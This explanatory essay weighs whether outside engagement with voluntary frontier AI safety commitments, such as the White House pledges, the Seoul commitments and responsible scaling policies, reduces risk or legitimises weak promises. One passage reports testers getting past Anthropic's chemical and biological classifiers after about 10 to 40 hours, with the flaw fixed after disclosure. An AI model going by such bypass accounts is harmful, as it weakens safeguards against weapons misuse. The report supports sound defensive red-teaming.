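# Does engaging with imperfect AI industry safety commitments help, or does it legitimise weak ones?

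## What are these commitments, and what counts as engaging with them?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises about safety that AI companies make without being legally required to, and that they can change or drop. Since 2023, most leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have made several. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in extreme cases, withhold them. Researchers, campaigners, evaluators and governments have helped write some of these promises, and have praised, checked or criticised others.

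People who want AI to be safe disagree about whether this involvement does any good. The robustness argument is that engagement is worthwhile across many possible futures, both with and without regulation. The legitimation argument is that credible outsiders who engage with a weak commitment make it look adequate, which takes pressure off companies and lawmakers to do better.

### Promises to governments

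In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

- put models through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find dangerous or faulty behaviour) by their own staff and by outside experts
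- work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
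- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies had commercial reasons to do the last item anyway. The scope was also narrow. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they would not apply to another model at the level of GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the point of comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model. Apple signed in July 2024.

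The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not say what happens if a company breaks them. The Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). Ee and O'Brien add in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies agreed to red-team their models but did not explain how the results would affect decisions to release them.

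The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, partly closed that gap. Sixteen companies signed at first, including all seven original White House signatories and Cohere and IBM from the second round. The other seven were xAI, Europe's Mistral AI, the Korean firms Samsung Electronics and Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the Middle East, and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

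*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) has eight clauses. Signatories promise to assess risks across a model's life (clause I), to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III) and to set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). They also promise to keep improving at these tasks (V), to assign responsibility and resources for them inside the company (VI), to be open about how they carry them out (VII) and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play (VIII). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Here too there is no penalty, and a company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The White House Accord of September 2026 is another voluntary promise.

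### How a frontier safety framework works

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a company policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

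The commitments depend on what a model can do. A company first identifies ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger protection is needed. It then tests its models, usually before release and often during training and after release. The tests try to draw out everything a model can do, because a weaker test could miss a threshold the model has already crossed. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must tighten security around the weights and restrict what users can get from the model. If it cannot do so in time, it is supposed to halt deployment or development. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

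Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The corresponding safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, bounties for people who find ways around them, and security measures against theft of the model's weights.

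Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025. Deciding whether a model had crossed such a threshold proved difficult. In a post on the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. In such cases, the company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

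OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High", safeguards must be ready before release; at "Critical", they must also be in place during development. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. There may be good reasons to revise a rule when the situation it was written for arises, but OpenAI both writes the rules and has to follow them.

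Enforcement is mostly internal for the same reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, describes an officer who oversees compliance at Anthropic, an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly outside review of the main procedural commitments. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it made a larger change, dropping its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that a developer who paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Some of these commitments are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

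### Joint bodies

Members of a joint body promise to cooperate, but usually not to reach a given level of safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement of July 2023. According to Ee and O’Brien, its aims include identifying best practices and supporting independent, standardised evaluations. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Partnership on AI includes nonprofits and academic institutions as well as companies, so groups outside the industry can join. A company that disappoints its fellow members has rarely broken a specific promise, and expulsion is about the harshest penalty a voluntary association can impose.

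### From drafting to leaving

Engagement means taking part in a scheme by helping to draft it, signing it, joining it, endorsing it, evaluating it or advising on it. Monitoring from outside, refusing to take part and leaving are not engagement in this sense, but the list below includes them because a would-be participant has to weigh them as alternatives. The list runs from the closest involvement to the most distant.

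| Form | What the outsider does | Credibility lent | Influence gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Proposes or writes the terms | Considerable, if the role is public | High, while the wording is still open |
| Signing | Becomes a party, as a host government may | High | Strong before signature, slight afterwards |
| Joining | Takes a seat in a joint body | High, and lasts as long as membership | Depends on votes and on who sets the agenda |
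| Endorsing | Publicly welcomes a finished text | High for a trusted name | Usually low |
| Evaluating | Tests models or safeguards with the company's cooperation | Considerable, even if the findings are mixed | Moderate to high, through inside information |
| Monitoring from outside | Checks public evidence without joining or endorsing | Low, though a company can advertise a good result | Low to moderate, through publicity |
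| Refusing | Declines to take part | None | Low, unless the scheme needs the name |
| Leaving | Withdraws after taking part | Takes back some of what it lent | Can be large once, then access ends |

The credibility that engagement lends a commitment doesn't always match the influence it gains over the text. METR's early work on frameworks is the clearest case of drafting, and twelve companies now have policies of the type it proposed. Endorsement gains less influence for the credibility it lends, because the text is already final. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's 2026 revision and later came to view it more favourably, but objected that Anthropic would still largely grade its own work. Defenders of the policy can quote the approval and omit the objection. Comments after publication do have some effect. Anthropic clarified two passages after readers raised them, though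 it says neither edit significantly changed the substance.

An evaluator sees more than a commentator does. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to an assessment by METR, which published findings the next month. A monitor keeps more distance but gets less information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had disclosed. A company that kept a promise in private would have scored zero on it. But the researchers didn't need anyone's permission to publish, and they didn't endorse the scheme.

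Towards the far end of the scale, people put their effort elsewhere. After the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that frameworks were useful as one layer of defence, but that most of the safety movement's political energy should go to binding law. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, who had argued from that experience that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Their case suggests why someone who leaves a company can be more persuasive than an outsider who refused to engage with it.

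### What makes a commitment weak

A commitment is weak if it is vague, if it requires little beyond current practice, if outsiders cannot check it, or if breaking it has no consequences. The same promise can pass some of these tests and fail others. A useful example is the strongest sentence in the Seoul text, in clause IV, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds.

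The required action is clear, but the conditions that trigger it are loosely defined. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out the vaguest thresholds.

How much the clause required depended on the signatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of the summit, and the UK government allowed for this when it asked for frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already". Most of the other thirteen original signatories had to do something new to meet the clause.

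It is hard to check. An outsider would need to know the company's test results and its estimate of the remaining risk, and clause VII lets a company withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Governments may see more than the public does. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests suggests that even two honest assessors with full access could disagree about whether it was time to stop.

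The Center for AI Safety held that companies can violate such policies "without serious repercussions". One reader, who claimed experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, replied that this was too simple. A company that breaks its word looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, may face liability for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders, and will find it hard to dismantle the teams and procedures it has set up. These consequences are real but uncertain, and a company can reduce them by openly amending a promise before it would otherwise break it. Amending a promise can still damage trust, however, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped the pause. Clause IV is therefore fairly demanding for most signatories and fairly clear about what they must do, but weak on checking compliance and on the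 consequences of a breach.

### The question

Whether to engage with a commitment, even a weak one, depends on whether the specific act of engagement reduces risk compared with what would otherwise have happened. Risk here means the chance of severe harm from frontier AI, so adding signatories or improving a policy's wording counts only if it changes what companies or governments do.

The question also has to be asked separately for each act, because what would have happened otherwise differs. A professor who praised the White House text after seven companies had agreed to it could not have caused their promises, so the fair comparison is the same promises without the praise. Someone who drafts the first framework of its kind has to compare it with what might have existed otherwise, such as no framework, one that a company wrote alone, or perhaps an earlier law.

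Evidence on either comparison is hard to find. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had done anything they would not have done without the commitment. The White House did not ask for such a report in its 2023 text. More than two years later, the researchers still found it highly uncertain from public information what companies had done to fulfil their promises.

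## Why might engagement be worthwhile whether or not regulation comes?

The robustness argument is appealing when there is so little evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because anyone who accepts it can act without first predicting what governments will do. Holden Karnofsky made an influential version of it in October 2023. He had worked with METR to develop and promote RSPs while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

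### Karnofsky's two futures

Karnofsky (2023) would have preferred stricter measures. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on general improvements to AI and on making more of the hardware most useful for training it. He thought that if companies built very advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path, there was a chance of between 10% and 90% that the world would end up run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), or in a state about as bad.

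He doubted that campaigning for such a pause would produce one. It might instead produce a partial pause, such as a ban in some countries that led researchers to move to others. Or governments might limit large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would be unusually fast once the limit ended. He could not tell whether outcomes like these would be better than no pause.

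Karnofsky argued that RSPs were a "robustly good compromise" with people who saw the matter differently. Some thought the risks were far-fetched. Others thought the risks were real but expected safety research to keep up, or cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. All of them could still agree that a company should stop if its model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Someone who thinks that point is decades away gives up little by agreeing. Karnofsky expected this broader consensus to make good regulation easier to pass. He also thought ideal rules would be very hard to design, so it would help if companies made a first attempt and others learned from its faults.

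Everyone on Karnofsky's list worries less about AI than he does. The list leaves out people who want development to stop now, and an RSP may look to them like permission to continue. The compromise still makes sense to people who doubt the danger, but it offers much less to those who think the danger is greater or closer than Karnofsky does.

He admitted that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, and either decide not to regulate or write RSPs into law when they could have done something more ambitious. But he judged this risk fairly low and worth taking. If there was strong political support for rules well beyond what companies wanted, he expected lawmakers to treat the industry's standards as a minimum. If there was not, those standards would be the main protection available, and including conditions for pausing in them would be a major benefit.

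Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary even with RSPs, and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had also predicted that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and presented RSPs as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves.

He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. One reader asked how far this explained his preference for RSPs over an immediate pause. Anyone can check the argument's logic, but his interests matter more where it rests on his own judgement, as in his prediction that lawmakers would treat industry standards as a minimum, for which he gave no examples.

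### How else could voluntary commitments help?

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued that supporters of a pause should want RSPs too. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and he said they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He thought companies would find this easier to accept than an immediate halt, because the strictest terms apply only to future models and businesses give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also argued that early successes would build influence, as American presidents tend to get more through Congress after they have already won there.

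In Hubinger's plan, governments then turn the policies into law. He thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had adopted a safety standard and 20% had not, because the remedy is obvious. But these promises are easy to obtain because they concern sacrifices a company may not have to make for, say, three years, which also makes them weaker evidence that the company will follow through.

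Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped refine and promote the idea, put more weight on what regulators could learn. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that RSPs show regulators what companies already do, which can help them design or justify a rule. Companies also develop procedures and experience that many forms of regulation would need. A published policy also gives critics a definite target, and Christiano welcomed criticism that identified specific failures because it could push companies to improve and show lawmakers why stricter requirements were needed.

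He thought very good RSPs, properly carried out, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He also accepted that the remaining risk could be too high to call "responsible", and worried that the name might give a false sense of security. His case for engaging depended on the alternative, as he had mostly recommended voluntary RSPs where he thought companies or governments would otherwise do less. He thought RSPs would help regulation, partly because of conversations with people who knew more about policy, and said he was not an expert himself.

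Practice is valuable inside companies as well. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its RSP. He believes the policy led Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak (trick into bypassing their safeguards) for help with chemical and biological weapons (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The work needed many teams with different managers and priorities to cooperate, and a public goal, with an officer responsible for it, gave them a reason to do so. When staff later considered changing the safeguards, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

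This is an insider's judgement of his own project, and Karnofsky was unsure whether the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was less impressed, and estimated in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that about ten hours of work would jailbreak practically any model. Another commenter replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards announced in 2025 did not cover. One of the testers behind that example then wrote that they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw was fixed after they reported it. The safeguards seem to have made misuse harder, though perhaps not by much for someone already willing to spend months making a weapon.

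A voluntary practice can also matter in court, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Existing law already applies to AI. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, used a 1991 law on automated calls to fine a political consultant $6 million for imitating President Biden's voice. Wildeford extends the point to negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what similar companies do, so a company may have trouble defending itself if it omits a precaution that addresses a recognised risk, has general expert support and has become common in the industry.

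This mechanism needs no new statute, so it works in both of Karnofsky's futures. It also relies partly on expert support, which gives outsiders a direct role. But a weak common practice helps defendants. American courts can find a whole industry careless, but a company that matched its competitors is in a better position than one that did less. Lawsuits also come after the harm. Wildeford contrasts AI with the 1911 dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it.

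Fear of the consequences of breaking a public promise may also improve a company's behaviour. Karnofsky hoped that, under RSPs, companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. Wildeford adds that a company that backs down may face public anger and government action if people are paying attention. But his own example is discouraging, because Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in 2025.

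Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment was slower and more public. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed about a year to complete it. He cites this as evidence that companies cannot revise these policies whenever they like. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that most mainstream coverage then described Anthropic as abandoning or weakening its core safety promises. The commitment did not prevent Anthropic from changing course, but it made the change slow and embarrassing.

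### When "better either way" is not enough

Karnofsky's two futures fit in a small table. The columns are the political situations an outsider might face, and the rows are the choices.

| | Strong political support for strict rules | Weak political support |
|---|---|---|
| **Support voluntary commitments** | Strict law that starts from tested industry practice | No strict law, but companies take some precautions |
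| **Hold back** | Strict law that officials must design from scratch | No strict law and fewer precautions |

Whether or not regulation comes, the outcome is better if outsiders support voluntary commitments than if they don't. So it seems that outsiders should support the commitments even if they have no idea whether regulation is coming. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. It is valid if supporting the commitments has no effect on whether regulation comes, but it can fail if support makes regulation more or less likely.

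Suppose a town by a river is deciding whether to fill sandbags. Sandbags would help if the government built a flood wall, because walls sometimes leak, and they would help more if it didn't. But suppose the government builds walls only for towns that have no protection. The town could then lose its wall by filling sandbags. That would leave it safer than a town with neither sandbags nor a wall, but less safe than if it had done nothing and the government had built the wall.

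Voluntary commitments could likewise make lawmakers feel that someone is already dealing with the problem. Outsiders who support them may then end up with a few voluntary precautions instead of strict law. Engagement is still the better choice if its benefits with or without regulation outweigh this loss, which is the fall in the chance of strict law multiplied by how much safer strict law would make the world. If strict law is worth far more than voluntary precautions, even a small fall in its chances could cancel out the benefits. Karnofsky and Christiano both think voluntary action is no substitute for regulation, so they can't dismiss a small fall.

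Critics argue that engagement itself affects whether regulation comes. One reader of Christiano's post replied that RSPs create a perception of safety and distract from policies that would prevent harm. Others also dispute that engagement helps in either case. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* predicts that the RSP framework will be "negative by default" and proposes building on established risk management methods instead. A badly designed framework might be worse than none, whether or not regulation comes.

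Habryka was more concerned about where people had put their effort. In his account, the AI safety community had to choose in about 2023 between campaigning for immediate limits on AI development and seeking agreement on what companies would do if their models became dangerous. He thinks about 60% of its talent and funding went into the second, including the organisations that test models. If so, the decision to engage left fewer people trying to build support for strict rules, and that support is the difference between the two columns.

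Several people disputed his account. A member of METR's staff wrote that only two or three of the organisation's employees had come from full-time technical work on AI safety, and another commenter replied by listing 14 who had earlier ties to the field. Someone who appears to be Karnofsky replied that interest in testing models predated RSPs and had other justifications, and that he saw almost no political appetite for immediate limits. Even if everyone agreed on who had worked where, it would still be unclear how much more support those people could have won as campaigners.

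Karnofsky's 2026 post treats the political environment as "a given". Another reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that AI companies help create that environment, and that Anthropic's chief executive could tell the public a pause was possible and desirable. A single academic who advises on a company's safety policy will hardly affect the chance of a new law, so the table is still a reasonable guide for that person. It is a poor guide for a leading AI company, or for a large part of a movement deciding together, because their choices can change what lawmakers believe is necessary.

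Supporters of engagement don't accept the condition either, but they think engagement makes regulation more likely. Hubinger wanted RSPs largely because he expected them to lead to law. Christiano thought they made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder. If they are right, engagement helps within each future and also makes the better one more likely. Both sides therefore need to know whether engagement makes strict law more or less likely, and by how much, even though the two-future argument was appealing because it seemed to avoid that question.

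The table omits an outcome that Karnofsky warned of in 2023, which is that governments might simply copy RSPs into law and require nothing beyond the industry's own standards. By 2026, he reported that much of the most promising regulation consisted of requiring companies to have something like an RSP, but that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. One commenter disagreed, citing the European Union's Code of Practice, under which companies may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

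### Did the proponents change their minds?

Karnofsky still described the same two futures in 2026. He had hoped that voluntary practices would be a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it was weak. By then, political will was weak. He noted that RSPs appeared in 2023, when the prospects for ambitious regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extending that year's trend would have expected much more by 2026.

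He has changed his mind about what voluntary commitments can achieve in that future. In 2023, the benefit he named was that industry standards would include conditions for pausing. In 2026, he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thought committing to do so had never been a good idea. He maintains that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and METR's original proposal did allow companies to continue in some circumstances if competitors were racing ahead. Even so, he no longer expects the main benefit he had once expected without regulation. He now hopes for precautions that don't slow companies down much, public reports on risk, and practices that lawmakers may later require because companies already follow them.

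He also found that a demanding commitment could do harm. Anthropic's next set of thresholds implied protecting its models from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could greatly damage the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But when no law holds competitors to the same standard, a strict promise gives a company a reason to underestimate its own risks, which is a problem for the robustness argument even if engagement has no effect on politics. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its justifications for changing the policy.

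He may have changed his mind about a pause, too. In 2023, he wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. According to the reply that appears to be his, a global pause that year would, in hindsight, have been worse than a pause at the point the original RSP implied, because researchers would have lost opportunities to learn while the risk of catastrophe barely fell. He had been an outside supporter of RSPs with a family interest in Anthropic, but by the time of the reply he was an employee who had led the revision he was defending.

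Hubinger has gone further in giving up his original argument. A reviewer of his post wrote in early 2025 that there was no likely path to good RSPs at 80% of companies soon enough, and that durable regulation might not follow even if there were. Hubinger replied that government action had always been part of his plan. A year later, after Anthropic changed its policy, he wrote that people should "downweight the theory of change of RSPs now". That theory of how RSPs would make AI safer had depended heavily on their becoming law, which he by then considered extremely unlikely. He said the new policy relied on transparency instead. His 2023 case was therefore strong in only one of Karnofsky's two futures. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, also acknowledged that the company had misjudged how the political environment would turn out.

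Habryka and Karnofsky drew opposite lessons from the same disappointment. Habryka called the years spent on conditional commitments a huge waste of resources and urged people to campaign for immediate limits. Karnofsky, if the reply is his, argued that the lack of political will counted even more against the movement for an immediate pause than against RSPs. Habryka answered that he had never expected much support for slowing AI down, and that by 2026 there was, if anything, slightly more than he had predicted in 2023.

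## How could engagement make weak commitments look adequate?

Critics of RSPs have suggested four ways engagement could make strict law less likely. First, a trusted outsider may vouch for a text they had no power to change. Second, people who call a policy "responsible" assert what is in dispute. Third, company staff may tell safety advocates that a promise is stronger than its written version. Fourth, experts may limit their work to policies that companies will accept, and discussion may narrow to those policies too.

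### Policies that change little

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested why an organisation might adopt a policy and carry on as before. Organisations need to work efficiently, but they also need approval from governments, investors and the public. They gain this approval by adopting the formal structures people expect of a well-run organisation, such as a planning department or a safety officer. When those structures would get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Schools, for example, take great care over who is qualified to teach and which class a pupil belongs in, but rarely inspect lessons.

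A decoupled organisation tends to keep its goals vague, avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith. It also needs other signs that it is doing well, and Meyer and Rowan listed endorsements by important people among them. An AI company could likewise publish thresholds and appoint an officer but keep releasing models on the same schedule, with praise from respected safety researchers taking the place of inspection.

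Anthropic fits this description only in part. If Karnofsky is right, the RSP led to stronger defences against jailbreaks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls its effect on security mixed. The company put more people and effort into security and limited how fast data could leave its systems, but there was confusion about what standard it was trying to reach. A purely ceremonial policy would not have caused that much work. But a company can follow its policy faithfully and still leave the risk too high, which was the main worry of the RSP framework's most detailed early critic.

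### Campos's critique

Siméon Campos wrote *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* in 2023, after about ten months of work on AI standards in European and international bodies. He argued that companies in dangerous industries have to show that their risks are below an acceptable level, and that "we don't know" counts as a failure. A company first states how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It then searches systematically for ways that harm could happen, estimates the risk of each, reduces the risks to within that limit, monitors them, and reports to the people who could be harmed. For example, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to once in 10,000 years.

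Campos thought RSPs left out the acceptable level of risk, the number on which all of this depends. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world, but he pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. METR had suggested a threshold for biological weapons at which most people with a life sciences degree could, with a model's help, do as well as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could, which nobody could answer without first deciding how much risk was acceptable.

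Campos also found no process for discovering dangers that nobody had listed. Such dangers can be real, as at Chernobyl, where the engineers had not thought their accident was possible. He objected to METR's exception for companies whose competitors were racing ahead, which he called the "white knight clause". Anthropic adopted a weaker version of this clause. Companies that used METR's version would have to justify themselves to their boards, staff and governments. But Campos wrote that every company believes it is one of the good ones, and that a government inattentive enough to need a white knight would do little to deter them.

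A numerical limit would make a broken promise easier to recognise, but it is hard to tell whether a model meets one. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Some of their informal guesses were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. Karnofsky reported in 2026 that even a well-funded randomised trial had not settled Anthropic's doubts about biological weapons. Campos argues that nuclear engineers also had little data on rare accidents in the 1970s, and became more careful by practising such estimates.

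### Endorsement

Few legislators can judge a threshold for biological weapons themselves, so they may look at who approves of it. If a researcher known for worrying about AI welcomes a policy with the gaps that Campos described, a legislator may reasonably conclude that the problem is being dealt with.

Two people who work on AI safety discussed this danger in a 2023 dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* The more sceptical one called Anthropic's policy an IOU because the company had put off its most important decisions. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the level for more dangerous models, by the time it reached ASL-3. The other speaker thought there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce tests and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first. The sceptic roughly agreed but feared the other 40%, in which the policy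 would never materialise after persuading people to stop criticising Anthropic and winning it the support of leaders in AI safety.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company began treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model in May 2025 without having publicly defined ASL-4 in its updated policy. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anyone who had praised the original policy for what it would eventually contain had endorsed something Anthropic could redesign.

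Some critics went further and accused the endorsers of dishonesty. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) claimed that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but were much louder in their support for RSPs. They said that, as a result, people often told them that wanting to stop was a minority view even among those who worried about AI. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

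The replies were mostly critical. One reader pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't conceal their preference for $20. Christiano, whom the post singled out for his silence, answered that he had never hidden his views. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, doubted that the people accused held the belief attributed to them. He thought that well-run RSPs could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them, and he noted that many people saw little use in pausing large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. But he agreed that people should state their views on the risk clearly, and called it "sketchy" to withhold true opinions to keep respect and gain power.

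Entirely honest people can give a politician the wrong idea if they mention their second choice in every meeting and their first choice only when someone asks. The charge of lying seems too strong, at least as a general one.

The best remedy for this is to say publicly that the scheme is not enough. Campos drafted a disclaimer to open every RSP. In it, the company would say that the RSP was a voluntary promise it had made alone, during a race, and that it could not show that the promise was sufficient and did not recommend it as public policy. The disclaimer would also point to a second document listing the measures that the company did think sufficient. Karnofsky had a similar aim in *We're Not Ready*, where he set out his views partly so that nobody would infer from his lack of campaigning that he opposed stronger measures. He later told Campos that METR had edited its introduction to RSPs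 along these lines, and mentioned a footnote in particular.

A disclaimer counteracts an endorsement if it reaches the same people. One on the first page of a policy has a fair chance of doing so, but one in a footnote has a much smaller chance. Endorsers also can't control how others use their names. In October 2023 a campaign group called Control AI, whose director also worked at Leahy's company Conjecture, sent a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano's estimates of the danger. A slogan on the back of the truck attacked responsible scaling, which Christiano supported. Habryka thought the video represented Christiano's beliefs accurately, but worried that passers-by would assume Christiano agreed with the campaign.

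### Naming

Critics objected to the name "responsible scaling", where scaling means building larger and more capable models. The sceptic in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* says the name implies that scaling can be done responsibly and that an AI company should normally continue with it. The dialogue also quotes James Payor, who preferred "AGI Scaling Policy" and thought the original name made it harder to coordinate a halt.

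The sceptic found the same fault in METR's definition, in which an RSP "specifies" the capabilities that a developer can handle safely. A policy can only specify what the developer believes it can handle. The other speaker accepted the point and suggested adding the word "claim", so that readers would see that the statement could be disputed.

Campos wanted companies to use "voluntary safety commitments" instead, since that name does not imply the result of a safety test that no one has run. He added that "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate if there was a 1% chance of catastrophe. The sceptic proposed "conditional pause commitments", under which companies would state when they would pause and when they would resume. That term also has a drawback, because it leaves out the safeguards that determine whether a pause is necessary.

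The more optimistic speaker agreed that the name "responsible scaling policy" was probably a mistake but doubted that it mattered much, and later naming choices give this view some support. OpenAI called its policy a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind chose Frontier Safety Framework. The Seoul text refers to safety frameworks, and METR itself now writes about "frontier AI safety policies". Anthropic has kept the original name. The harm from the word "responsible", if any, probably came mostly in 2023, when governments were first hearing about these policies. "Safety framework" is also a flattering name, though it implies less about whether to continue scaling.

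Campos's disclaimer would only partly solve this problem, because people repeat a title in headlines, speeches and hearings without the opening paragraph that contains the disclaimer. A company could change the title with almost no effort, and the change would reach everyone who hears it.

### Shifting claims

Campos noticed that supporters of RSPs could defend either METR's general framework, which allowed very strict commitments, or the policy a particular company had published. When critics called a policy weak, supporters could say that it was only a first version and that companies would raise their ambitions. Campos asked for an example of any industry doing so within five years. Aviation had improved, he wrote, but over decades and after many crashes. Karnofsky replied that individual companies often revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards. Anthropic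 revised its policy repeatedly, but in 2026 it removed the commitment many supporters had valued most.

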